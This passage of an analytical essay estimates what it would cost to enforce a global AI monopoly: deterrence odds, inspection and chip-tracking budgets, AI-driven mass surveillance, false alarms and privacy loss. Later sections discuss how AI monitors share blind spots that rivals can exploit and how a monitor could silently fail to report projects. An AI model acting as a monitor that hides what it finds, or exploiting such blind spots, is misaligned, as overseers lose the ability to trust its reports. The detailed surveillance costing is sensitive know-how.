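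Suppose the rival has 600 warheads, roughly as many as China. If the holder disables 95 per cent, 30 are left. To have a 90 per cent chance of leaving none, the holder's chance of missing any given warhead must be no more than about 1 in 5,700, assuming that the misses are independent. In reality they would not be, because one overlooked submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could produce weapons capable of undoing nuclear deterrence, so the monopoly holder may one day be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. But it would need a very large lead in AI to do that, and until it has disarmed them it can't safely stop them from closing that lead. The rivals would also have strong reason to act before the lead became large enough.

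The alternative is to bring the nuclear powers into the coalition that holds the monopoly. The coalition would then have fewer countries to coerce, but any member could leave or cheat on the others. Several members would still be able to hurt each other, so both doctrines, and the objections to them, would apply within the coalition.

### When a violation goes unpunished

Each time the holder finds a violation and does nothing, other countries have reason to think they are less likely to be stopped. Suppose the holder finds 95 per cent of projects in time and has acted against all nine it has found. A cautious rival might estimate the chance that it will act again by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 10 out of 11, or 91 per cent. If the holder then lets a tenth project go, the estimate falls to 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent. Because the holder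 finds only 95 per cent of projects in time, the rival's estimated chance of being stopped falls from 86 to 79 per cent.

That is enough to change some decisions. Under the deterrence rule Parshall uses, the holder could previously deter anyone who stood to gain up to 6.3 times what they might lose. That limit is now 3.8 times, so a country that stands to gain five times what it might lose decides to try. If enough such countries raise the number of attempts from one a decade to one a year, the monopoly's chance of lasting a century falls from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent, even if the holder stops every project it finds from then on. By the same estimate, the holder would have to act ten more times in a row to restore its reputation.

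These numbers are invented, and real governments would also consider why the holder had not acted. If the holder had backed down from a nuclear-armed state, a country without nuclear weapons would learn little about its own odds of being stopped. But that country would see that nuclear weapons can deter the holder, and might decide to build them before it tried to build advanced AI.

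## What the regime would cost each year

The yearly cost of enforcing an AI monopoly is the sum of six terms:

yearly cost = sites × cost per site + chips × cost per chip + satellites and sensors + intelligence + enforcement + lost output

Lost output is what the world doesn't produce because people can't use compute freely. It is a cost of the monopoly, even though it doesn't appear in the holder's budget.

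The yearly cost depends mainly on how much hardware the holder has to watch. A narrow regime covers large data centres and newly sold AI chips. A broad regime adds small clusters and chips already in use. A total regime covers every computing device, down to gaming cards and phones. Real budgets give a fair idea of some cost items, but others are little better than guesses, so each item below has a low, central and high value.

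### What monitoring costs today

Nuclear inspection is surprisingly cheap. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or about $200 million at $1.15 to the euro. The IAEA made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 sites in 2024, so this comes to about $150,000 per site and $66,000 per inspection. Including a fair share of the agency's administration would raise the cost per site to about $190,000. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to the agency's head of safeguards, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. Each of those days therefore costs about $14,000, which covers laboratories, analysts and equipment as well as the inspector. In 2025 the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation,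 resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Other programmes give a sense of scale. The figures for the test-ban network, the chemical weapons inspectorate, intelligence and financial-crime checks are rounded:

| Programme | Yearly cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test-ban monitoring | $0.13 billion | About 300 sensor stations and a data centre |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | $0.1 billion | The whole organisation, including inspections of chemical plants |
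| IAEA nuclear verification | $0.2 billion | Over 1,300 sites |
| US export control bureau (BIS) | $0.45 billion | All its work, if Congress grants the 2027 request |
| UN regular budget | $3.45 billion | The UN's core work, excluding peacekeeping missions |
| US intelligence | $115 billion | Civilian and military agencies, as requested for 2026 |
| Firms' financial-crime checks | $206 billion | Checks on customers and payments worldwide, in 2023 |

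The UN figure comes from UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). The estimate for financial-crime checks comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells software for these checks and so has some incentive to give a high figure.

The three treaty bodies cost little partly because states let their inspectors in. The IAEA stopped all its field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the war, according to its director general (IAEA (2026)), and a bigger budget would not have restored access. The treaty bodies also save money by leaving the search for secret sites largely to national intelligence agencies, which cost hundreds of times as much.

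Financial-crime checks are the closest thing to monitoring everyone. They cost roughly $45 a year for each of the about 4.6 billion adults who have a financial account. They don't work very well, as the UN estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the money that criminals launder.

### Signal timing or inspectors

A holder can save a lot of money by choosing the right way to check where chips are. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with signal timing, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario.

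The IAEA's costs suggest that checking chips by signal timing would be cheaper than sending inspectors. If an inspector's visit to a site with 1,000 chips costs $66,000, checking each chip costs $66. Signal timing relies mostly on software, and in 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Across tens of millions of chips, that is a few cents each. A real system would cost more because staff would have to investigate why thousands of chips had stopped replying, but it could cost many times more and still be cheaper than inspections.

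The finding doesn't depend on one choice of inputs, but it measures chips detected per dollar, and a monopoly holder would care more about finding large hidden clusters. Signal timing could find thousands of chips that careless resellers had moved and still miss a cluster of 16,000 whose owner had extracted the keys. An expensive inspection that found the cluster would be worth more to the holder than all the cheap detections together. Feldgoise says that signal timing has serious limitations, and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra trouble for smugglers would deter. Avellar recommends keeping inspections for high-risk exports because inspections take so much labour, and a holder would presumably do the same.

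### Sites and chips

For the narrow regime, the low estimate is $75 million a year. It assumes 500 sites, roughly the number of data centres above 10 megawatts, at the IAEA's average of $150,000 each. The central estimate is $1.5 billion, which assumes 1,000 sites at about $1.5 million each, with two inspectors spending one day a week at each site. The high estimate is $15 billion, which assumes 3,000 sites at about $5 million each, with one inspector always present.

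Even the highest of these costs is small compared with the value of the hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, cost $7 billion. A permanent inspector would add less than 0.1 per cent of that each year.

Small clusters are cheaper to inspect, but there are many more of them. If a tenth of the world's 60 million H100-equivalents are in small clusters averaging 120 each, there are 50,000 such clusters, and inspecting each one once a year at $66,000 would cost $3.3 billion. If the clusters are larger, there might be only 10,000, and a single inspector-day at each would cost $140 million. If they are smaller, there might be 200,000, and inspecting them at the IAEA's average cost per site would bring the total to $30 billion.

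The cost per chip depends on whether the holder wants to know only where the chip is or also what it is doing. Equipment that checks what a chip is doing would cost some fraction of the chip's price, which has fallen a lot. Epoch AI finds that the chips sold at the end of 2025 gave about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second per dollar. An H100 performs 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second, so one H100-equivalent cost about $11,000 then and may cost less than $8,000 now. *A system overview* sets cost targets for the equipment of 1 to 10 per cent of the hardware cost. At a rounded price of $10,000 per H100-equivalent, equipment that meets those targets and lasts five years would cost $20 to $200 per H100-equivalent a year.

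Adding an allowance for the registry and for investigating alarms gives a central value of $30 per H100-equivalent a year and a high value of $300. The low value, $1, covers signal timing and a registry but no check on what the chip does. About 40 million H100-equivalents have gone on sale in the past year, so tracking them would cost $40 million in the low case, $1.2 billion in the central case and $12 billion in the high case. The other 20 million or so are older, and many lack the features that make tracking easy. At $5, $100 or $500 each, they would add $100 million, $2 billion or $10 billion in the broad regime.

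The total regime would also have to cover about 6.75 billion gaming cards, personal computers and phones. The low estimate of $1 per device a year assumes that manufacturers do most of the work, for example by building in a lock. The high estimate of $40 is close to what financial firms spend per customer. At the central estimate of $10, covering consumer devices alone would cost $68 billion a year.

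### Satellites, spies and enforcement

Satellite photographs are a modest expense. At the lowest commercial price FAS quotes, about $15 per square kilometre, one set covering all the world's land outside Antarctica would cost $2 billion. For the narrow regime, the central value is based on one such set a year, the low value on photographs of an area the size of China once a year, and the high value on four full sets. Looking for smaller sites would take more frequent photographs, so the low, central and high values for the broad regime are based on one, four and twelve sets a year. The total regime needs no more than that, because satellites can't see a gaming card inside a home.

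Intelligence costs are harder to estimate. The American intelligence system, the world's biggest, costs $115 billion a year, and a holder could probably use some of its existing satellites, intercepts and spies to search for AI projects. The estimates assume spending equal to 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the American budget for the narrow regime, and 5, 20 or 100 per cent for the broad regime. The total regime has to cover ordinary people in every country, so its values are 20, 100 and 300 per cent, and even the highest may be too low.

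Enforcement covers investigators, courts, embargoes, saboteurs and armed forces on standby. The low value for the narrow regime is $0.5 billion, about what the US government wants to spend on BIS. That is surely too little to keep a monopoly, given how many chips smugglers got past BIS when its budget was smaller. The central value is $5 billion, and the high value is $50 billion, roughly 5 per cent of American military spending. The broad and total regimes would need more because they have far more possible offenders. None of these values includes the cost of a war, which could exceed the rest of the estimate.

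### What the rest of the world would lose

The price owners pay for AI compute gives a rough estimate of its value. If buildings, networks and cooling cost about as much as the chips, each H100-equivalent costs $20,000, or $4,000 a year over five years, plus about $600 a year for electricity. Sixty million of them cost nearly $300 billion a year. The owners must expect at least that much value in return, though some may be wrong.

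The narrow regime would destroy more of this value if data centres had to shut down than if they could keep running. If monitoring slows permitted work by only 1 per cent, the loss is $3 billion. The central value assumes a 10 per cent loss, partly from monitoring and partly from useful projects that owners abandon because they can't get approval. The high value assumes that all $300 billion disappears, which could happen if the holder started soon. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking their work aren't ready. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his view fits the early state of the pilots.

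The broad regime would also inspect small firms and universities, which are worse at handling paperwork than large cloud companies. The assumed loss is 5, 25 or 200 per cent of the $300 billion. The loss can exceed 100 per cent because customers often get more value from a service than it costs to provide.

The total regime would affect nearly every job through locked-down machines, permits and bans on making some products. The central assumption is that this would reduce world output by 1 per cent, or $1.2 trillion if output is about $120 trillion a year. That is equivalent to every worker losing 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. The low assumption is 0.1 per cent, or about two and a half minutes a week, and the high one is 5 per cent, or two hours. The choice of assumption affects the total more than everything the holder would spend on inspectors.

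### Adding up the three regimes

The yearly costs below are in billions of dollars, with the low, central and high values in that order:

| | Narrow regime | Broad regime | Total regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 0.1 / 1.5 / 15 | 0.2 / 5 / 45 | 0.2 / 5 / 45 |
| Chips and devices | 0.04 / 1.2 / 12 | 0.1 / 3 / 22 | 7 / 71 / 290 |
| Satellites and sensors | 0.15 / 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 / 24 | 2 / 8 / 24 |
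| Intelligence | 1 / 6 / 23 | 6 / 23 / 115 | 23 / 115 / 345 |
| Enforcement | 0.5 / 5 / 50 | 2 / 20 / 100 | 20 / 100 / 300 |
| Lost output | 3 / 30 / 300 | 15 / 75 / 600 | 120 / 1,200 / 6,000 |
| **Total, rounded** | 5 / 46 / 410 | 25 / 130 / 910 | 170 / 1,500 / 7,000 |
| **Share of world output** | 0.004 / 0.04 / 0.3% | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.8% | 0.1 / 1.25 / 6% |

Lost output is the largest cost in every column. It makes up about two-thirds of the central cost in the narrow regime, a little over half in the broad one and four-fifths in the total one. Intelligence and enforcement are the next largest costs. Inspecting sites and tracking chips, the items that most proposals discuss in detail, together cost only $2.7 billion in the narrow regime, less than the UN's regular budget.

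The range between the low and high totals is too wide, because the low total applies only if every term turns out cheap and the high total only if every term turns out expensive. The terms also affect each other. A holder that spends less on monitoring equipment may have to close more data centres, which moves the cost from its own budget to other people's.

Excluding lost output, the central estimates are about $16 billion a year for the narrow regime, $59 billion for the middle one and $300 billion for the total regime. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the narrow regime would take about 0.2 per cent of its budget and the total regime about 4 per cent. Premise 4 therefore looks fairly safe if the holder cares only about its own spending. But the people who lose output will want it back, and the holder might have to compensate them, sell them cheap AI services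 or spend more on making them comply.

The central estimate of the total regime's cost is 1.25 per cent of world output, about half of what the world spends on its armed forces. Bostrom's estimate for watching everyone directly is lower, at less than 1 per cent. So the regime wouldn't necessarily bankrupt the world. But the record of financial-crime checks suggests that it could fail despite the spending, and it might not find a few dozen gaming cards in a basement.

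### Costs that grow with AI

The estimate is for late 2026 and may soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and performance per dollar by about 49 per cent a year. These rates imply that spending on AI chips has more than doubled each year. If monitoring equipment costs a fixed share of the hardware, spending on it would grow at the same rate. Growth this fast can't continue for long, since another five doublings would bring spending on chips alone to about a tenth of world output.

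Lost output could grow even if the number of chips stopped growing. If AI came to provide a tenth of world output, and the narrow regime reduced AI's contribution by a tenth, the loss would be 1 per cent of world output. The narrow regime would then cost about as much as the total regime is estimated to cost today.

The table leaves out the possibility that a permanent regime would slow economic growth. If output would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year and the regime reduced that to 2.9 per cent, the world would be about 5 per cent poorer after fifty years and 9 per cent poorer after a century. That loss is larger than any total in the table, though economists might not be able to measure such a small change in growth. The regime could instead increase growth if the holder prevented wars or disasters that AI would have caused, but a monopolist's own forecasts of such benefits would deserve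 some suspicion.

### Set-up costs

The holder would also have to pay once to get each regime working:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow regime | $50 million | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Broad regime | $50 million | $110 billion | $650 billion |
| Total regime | $50 million | $310 billion | $2.7 trillion |

The low value is roughly what the UN Scientific Advisory Board's most optimistic experts expected it to cost to develop verification hardware. It assumes that owners register their old chips voluntarily and that the holder waits for people to replace their phones. The central and high values for development and installation are assumptions. For comparison, the test-ban network cost about $1 billion to build and was a much simpler job.

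The broad regime's set-up cost is mostly for buying old chips. The central value covers half of the 20 million older H100-equivalents at $10,000 each, and the high value covers all of them at their original price of about $30,000 each. Most commercial owners would probably accept a price closer to $10,000, since new chips now provide the same computing power for much less than the original price. The total regime's central value also includes replacing a tenth of the world's consumer devices early, at $300 each, and its high value includes replacing all of them.

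The broad regime's $110 billion setup cost is only $1.1 billion a year when spread over a century, compared with a yearly cost of $130 billion. Setting up a regime is also easier than keeping it fully funded. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the IAEA's 2025 regular budget, nearly a third, was still unpaid. The IAEA's 2026 budget is the same as in 2025, although the agency has more nuclear material to check and prices have risen.

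### The price of the last few projects

Catching most projects may be affordable when catching nearly all of them isn't worth the money. Parshall's model of random inspections gives a simple rule for how spending affects the escape probability, q. If every search has the same chance of finding a project that earlier searches missed, each tenfold reduction in q costs the same amount again:

yearly spending = K × log₁₀(1/q)

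Suppose K is $16 billion, the holder's own spending in the narrow regime, and rivals start one project a year. The first $16 billion then reduces q to 10 per cent, so it stops 0.9 projects a year. The next $16 billion stops only 0.09 more.

| Yearly spending | Escape probability | Extra projects stopped per year | Cost per extra project stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 10% | 0.9 | $18 billion |
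| $32 billion | 1% | 0.09 | $180 billion |
| $48 billion | 0.1% | 0.009 | $1.8 trillion |
| $64 billion | 0.01% | 0.0009 | $18 trillion |
| $80 billion | 0.001% | 0.00009 | $180 trillion |

Total spending rises only fivefold, but the cost of stopping one more project rises ten thousandfold. In the last row, that cost exceeds the world's annual economic output.

A holder that weighed costs against benefits would stop before then. If the monopoly is worth $1.2 trillion a year to it, a century of monopoly is worth $120 trillion. It should pay $18 trillion to prevent an escape but not $180 trillion, so it would settle for an escape probability of 0.01 per cent, which gives the monopoly a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century. Discounting later years at 3 per cent a year would reduce the monopoly's worth to about $40 trillion but would not change the decision. Only a holder that cared a great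 deal about the very distant future would pay for a lower probability.

A flaw shared by every search would make the last few projects even more expensive to find. If there were a 1 per cent chance that one trick defeats every search, raising yearly spending from $48 billion to $80 billion would reduce q only from about 1.1 to 1.0 per cent. The holder would do better to spend the extra $32 billion on looking for the trick, or on giving rivals less reason to try.

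### How a falling threshold raises the bill

The narrow regime is enough only while a rival needs a large site. At 10 megawatts, a site has room for about 6,400 H100s, and a rival now needs 16,000. The broad regime covers clusters down to 16 H100s, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. How soon a rival can get below these limits depends on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed:

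| Yearly fall in compute needed | Rival no longer needs a 10-megawatt site after | Rival needs no more than 16 H100s after |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 6 months | 4 years |
| Threefold | 10 months | 6 years |
| Twofold | 16 months | 10 years |
| 1.2-fold | 5 years | 38 years |
| 1.02-fold | 46 years | 350 years |

At the threefold rate, the holder would have to move from the narrow regime to the broad one within a year, and to the total regime about five years later. The central cost would rise about 33-fold in those six years, from $46 billion to $1.5 trillion. That is more than 70 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent for world output. The cost would then level off because there would be no more kinds of hardware to add, and the holder could in principle go on paying.

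Even these dates may be too late for the holder. The narrow regime does not cover old chips outside large data centres, so a rival could start collecting them immediately. Cheaper chips also let more people try. At late-2025 prices, 16,000 H100-equivalents cost about $180 million. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate and the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, the same capability will cost less than a $2,500 gaming card after seven and a half years, which almost any enthusiast could afford.

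A ban on AI research that reduced the yearly fall to a factor of 1.2 would keep the broad regime adequate for decades. On the central values, the broad regime costs about $1.4 trillion a year less than the total one. The holder could therefore spend ten times the American intelligence budget on suppressing research and still gain overall, provided the ban worked and didn't destroy as much output as it saved.

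## Whether AI can do the watching cheaply

Surveillance used to be expensive mainly because people had to open the letters, listen to the telephone calls and decide which of them mattered. AI can now do much of this work, so a monopoly holder might be able to watch far more people and places for the same money.

### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched the country's population unusually closely. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff. It also had about 189,000 informers, according to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, cited in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Together, that was one officer or informer for every 57 of East Germany's 16 million people.

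At the same ratio, a holder would need about 45 million officers and 95 million informers to watch the world. At $30,000 each per year, the officers alone would cost about $1.4 trillion a year, slightly more than 1 per cent of world output.

Following one suspect day and night takes even more labour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two officers on the suspect's trail takes a team of eight or nine. Technology had begun to replace this work before modern AI. *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (Schneier, 2014) relays an estimate that tracking a suspect with a GPS device is 28 times cheaper than having officers follow him. But the device shows only where the suspect went, and someone still has to work out what he was doing there.

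### The work AI can take over

A holder looking for covert projects would have to go through images, messages, purchases and sensor logs. AI makes all of these much cheaper to examine.

Having an AI model look once at satellite images of all the world's land outside Antarctica would cost about $140,000, while buying the images would cost about $2 billion. If each image covers a square 500 metres across, that land fills about 540 million images. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text or its equivalent in images or sound. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* counts an image as 258 tokens and lists a price of $1 per million image tokens for one of its models. These figures don't show whether the model would recognise a hidden data centre, and FAS found that automatic detection was still mostly conceptual.

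Models can also translate and summarise intercepted messages, which once took a trained listener for each language. A model could monitor purchases by comparing trade data, government contracts and company records, much as Kondi did, but for every chip importer every day.

The saving from using AI is clearest for sensor logs. On a million chips, Kimpson's detector would raise more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took a person five minutes to examine, about 9,500 people would have to be on duty at all times. A model that read 2,000 tokens about each alarm would cost about $200,000 a year at the lowest current prices.

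### Reading everyone's messages

Suppose a model reads 30,000 tokens a day about each of the world's 8 billion people. That is roughly 22,500 English words, probably enough to cover most people's messages, purchases and web browsing. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI prices, reports that in November the cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost $0.10 per million tokens of input. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* limits that rate to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which is more than enough here. The yearly cost is

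30,000 × 365 × 8 billion × ($0.10 / 1 million) ≈ $9 billion

Having AI read everyone's text would cost about $1.10 per person, which in total is less than a tenth of the American intelligence budget. A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour and a half to read one day's text about one other person. Covering everyone this way would take 1.5 billion people reading for eight hours every day.

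The world has enough chips for this. A model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, and the whole job would keep about 140,000 H100s busy, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute. A holder with its own chips might pay well under $9 billion.

Prices have also fallen very quickly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to $0.20 per million input tokens (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*), a drop of roughly 80 per cent (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The next version of Luna costs $0.10. At the price before the July cut, the same reading would have cost almost $90 billion.

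The estimate leaves out the cost of the model's output. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning about each person every day, at $0.50 per million, the total would rise to about $13 billion. The cheapest models are also much less able than the best. Willison reports that they score about 24 to 36 on one index of ability, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. They might miss a carefully worded message that a better model would detect.

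A holder could instead watch only a million specialists, such as AI researchers, chip engineers and people who build data centres. It could then afford much better models or much closer surveillance:

| What the model examines | Cost per person per year | A million specialists | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens of text a day, cheapest models | $1.10 | $1.1 million | $9 billion |
| The same text, frontier models at $8 per million tokens | $88 | $88 million | $700 billion |
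| 16 hours of sound a day | $79 | $79 million | $630 billion |
| 16 hours of video a day, one image a second | $678 | $680 million | $5.4 trillion |

The last two rows are based on the lowest prices Google lists for new sound and images, which apply to work that can wait, and on 25 tokens per second of sound. They cover only the AI's fees, not the cost of microphones, cameras or networks.

Analysing even sound and video of a million specialists would cost only about $0.8 billion a year. A million is generous, since by one estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the most important AI research. But a list of specialists would leave out self-taught people, and it would become less useful as AI took over the research and projects needed fewer specialists.

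### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a much more thorough system, meant for a technology so dangerous and easy to use that any individual could destroy a city. To prevent this, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

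The tag would send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would classify what the wearer was doing. If something looked suspicious, a human officer would watch the recording and could speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People could take off their tags only in places with enough other sensors. The system would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. AI and human supervisors would monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

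Bostrom calculates that watching everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output at an illustrative cost of about $140 per person per year. With 8 billion people and output of $120 trillion, the share would be 0.9 per cent. At the prices in the table, analysing sound and video for one person costs about $760 a year, more than five times Bostrom's figure. A tag that skipped silence and sent fewer images would be much cheaper, so a cost close to $140 seems achievable. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

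He argues that the system would protect civilisation from some technologies, but doesn't say whether this benefit outweighs the dangers. The system could help despots put down rebellions, and people who thought everything they said was being recorded might become bland and conformist. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even building the system and leaving it on standby would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

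Critics have sometimes missed these reservations. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending liberty against Bostrom's argument, called his plan a universal remedy. When a reader objected, the essayist conceded that the wording was sloppy.

The panopticon would only partly meet a monopolist's needs. Bostrom wants the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, such as destroying a city, but many people might approve of a project that ended someone else's AI monopoly. He also points out that a state's control over its own citizens doesn't solve the problem of dangerous states. A government running a covert project would control the tags in its own country, and could exempt its scientists or refuse to use tags at all. The monopolist would first have to gain power over that government.

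### Ten thousand innocent suspects

Cheap screening can flag more sites than anyone can investigate. Suppose the holder's software screens ten million sites, of which ten contain a covert project. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it also flags all ten sites with covert projects, only about one flagged site in a thousand contains one.

At the IAEA's average of $66,000 per inspection, visiting all 10,000 flagged sites would cost about $660 million. The holder could afford that once, but it would take more than three times as many inspections as the IAEA makes in a year, which is about 3,000. If the holder repeated the screening every month and the software made new mistakes each time, inspectors would have to make 120,000 visits a year, at a cost of about $8 billion. They would also need permission to enter the sites, or soldiers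 to force entry.

The problem gets much worse if the holder wants to miss almost nothing. Screening software usually gives each site a score and flags those above some cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more guilty sites but also flags more innocent ones. Suppose the scores of innocent and guilty sites form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and the software catches 90 per cent of guilty sites when it flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. Lowering the cut-off then has these effects:

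| Guilty sites caught | Innocent sites flagged | Innocent suspects | Cost of one round of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 10,000 | $0.7 billion |
| 99% | 2% | 200,000 | $13 billion |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1 million | $66 billion |
| 99.999% | 46% | 4.6 million | $300 billion |

To reach the last row, the holder would have to inspect almost half the sites in the world, so the software would save hardly any work. Better software or sensors would help by widening the gap between the two curves. The gap would have to be about 1.7 times as wide for the software to catch 99.999 per cent of guilty sites while flagging only 10,000 innocent ones.

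The holder could also use a better model to reread the files. Rereading 10,000 files of a million tokens each would cost only about $80,000 at frontier prices, and might clear most of the innocent sites without a visit. But a better model can't distinguish a factory from a data centre if the two look exactly alike in every available record. And each time the second model wrongly clears a site, a covert project goes undetected.

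Screening people would create even more suspects. If a model wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the world's population each day, that would be 8 million innocent people. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about 170,000 officers, almost twice the Stasi's full-time staff.

The number of false accusations people would tolerate depends on what they fear. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had destroyed several cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Monitoring the ten million sites produces a thousand innocent suspects for every guilty one, and the public would presumably be less willing to accept false accusations to protect a monopoly than to prevent nuclear terrorism.

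### Evaders have AI too

A rival can use AI to check its own records for anything suspicious before the holder does. It could also use AI to do work that would otherwise require more people to know the secret. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

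A monopoly would probably widen that gap, because the holder would keep improving its AI while preventing others from training better models. The holder could also compare records from many countries, while the rival would see only its own. But the rival needs its cover to work only once, and a slightly out-of-date model may be good enough to make one site's paperwork look ordinary.

Using AI to read messages for $9 billion a year also wouldn't expose a small project whose members talked only in person. Bostrom's panopticon would solve this by recording conversations. It would also record everything people typed, so encryption wouldn't hide their messages.

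### When every monitor makes the same mistake

If an AI model overlooks a certain kind of covert project, every copy of it will too, so a million copies do not provide a million independent checks. A rival that finds the flaw can exploit it anywhere the model is used.

Using several models would help only to the extent that they made different mistakes. Models from different companies may share mistakes because they learned from similar data. A monopoly holder that had shut down its competitors might also have only one family of models to choose from.

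AI monitors are easier to test and correct than a human workforce. The monopoly's holder could invent hundreds of thousands of covert projects, run the monitors against them, and update every copy when it found a mistake. It could never get that many real attempts to learn from, but the invented projects would test only for tricks it had thought of.

### What stays expensive

AI makes information cheaper to analyse, but the holder still has to get the information and act on it. Someone has to launch the satellites, install the meters and persuade a government to let inspectors in. A price of $0.10 per million tokens for reading data doesn't give the holder access to a foreign military network.

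AI would save less than one might expect from the falling price of tokens. Lost output is about four-fifths of the total regime's cost, so even if AI did all the holder's work for free, that regime would still cost about $1.2 trillion a year. Better screening could also reduce the lost output by allowing work that would otherwise be banned, but nobody knows by how much.

The Stasi's fate shows the risk of relying on information alone. The agency knew a great deal about its opponents, but the government it served couldn't or wouldn't use enough force to stop them. German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* (1989) includes the agency's count of about 160 opposition groups in June of that year, five months before the Berlin Wall fell.

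### Who monitors the monitors

A monopoly holder that relied on AI to find rivals would need to know that the AI was reporting what it found. A mistake in training could make it ignore some projects, or an engineer could secretly tell it to ignore one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

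The holder could have people check a sample of the AI's work. Rereading one in every 100,000 of the daily files on the world's population would take about 15,000 full-time readers. That is affordable, but the sample would be very unlikely to include the few files about a covert project. Readers would notice that a model was careless in general long before they noticed that it was protecting one particular rival.

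Using several models from different developers would make a single corrupt engineer less dangerous, as long as nobody controlled all the models. Keeping human officers in charge of raids and arrests would limit the damage from false reports, but it wouldn't help with a project the AI never reported. A holder that also let AI run its courts and ministries would have fewer people to notice that something was wrong.

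### Privacy and liberty

The $9 billion doesn't include the privacy people lose when a model reads their messages. Nobody has a reliable price for that privacy, but if the average person would pay even $10 a year to avoid the surveillance, the loss would be $80 billion a year, about nine times what the holder spends on reading.

At very little extra cost, the holder could also switch the same system from looking for hidden chips to other purposes, such as looking for strikes or opposition parties, by changing a paragraph of instructions. The Stasi needed officers who were willing to spy on churches, and some might have been slow to carry out the order. People who wanted to criticise the monopoly would know the holder could make this switch, and might keep quiet even if it never did. The holder would then hear fewer objections to its mistakes.

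Watching fewer people would reduce the harm. Alexander argues that rules on AI chips needn't reach ordinary devices, which suggests monitoring factories and data centres instead of private messages. But once better algorithms let a few gaming cards do the same work as AI chips, the monopoly holder would have to choose between protecting people's privacy and keeping its monopoly.

Inspections can also be designed to reveal less. Bostrom discusses "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the surveillance system can operate. Officials see only the information they need for a decision, with names removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to making such a system effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely that is in practice.

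AI suits this kind of inspection better than people do, because a human inspector can't be made to forget a company's trade secrets. A model could read the company's logs on a sealed computer and report only whether they showed forbidden training. Wiping the computer afterwards would leave no copy of what the model had read. One yes-or-no answer a week would reveal at most 52 bits of information a year, less than seven letters of ordinary computer text.

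The innocent suspects would get less protection, since the holder would want to look more closely at any site that failed the check. Companies and governments would also need to confirm that the sealed computer did only what the holder claimed. The holder might have to show them the monitoring software to convince them, which would help a rival learn what the holder was looking for.

Independent permission is even harder under a monopoly. A coalition could give each member a key so that no member could run the system alone, but if a single state could overrule everyone else, it could take the other keys.

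## Whether a cheap regime would last

A monopoly can end while its holder can still easily afford it, perhaps because its leaders lose interest or a corrupt official lets a rival through. If a political failure of this kind has a chance p of happening each year, then with n attempts a year and an escape probability of q, the monopoly's chance of lasting T years is

(1 − q)^(nT) × (1 − p)^T

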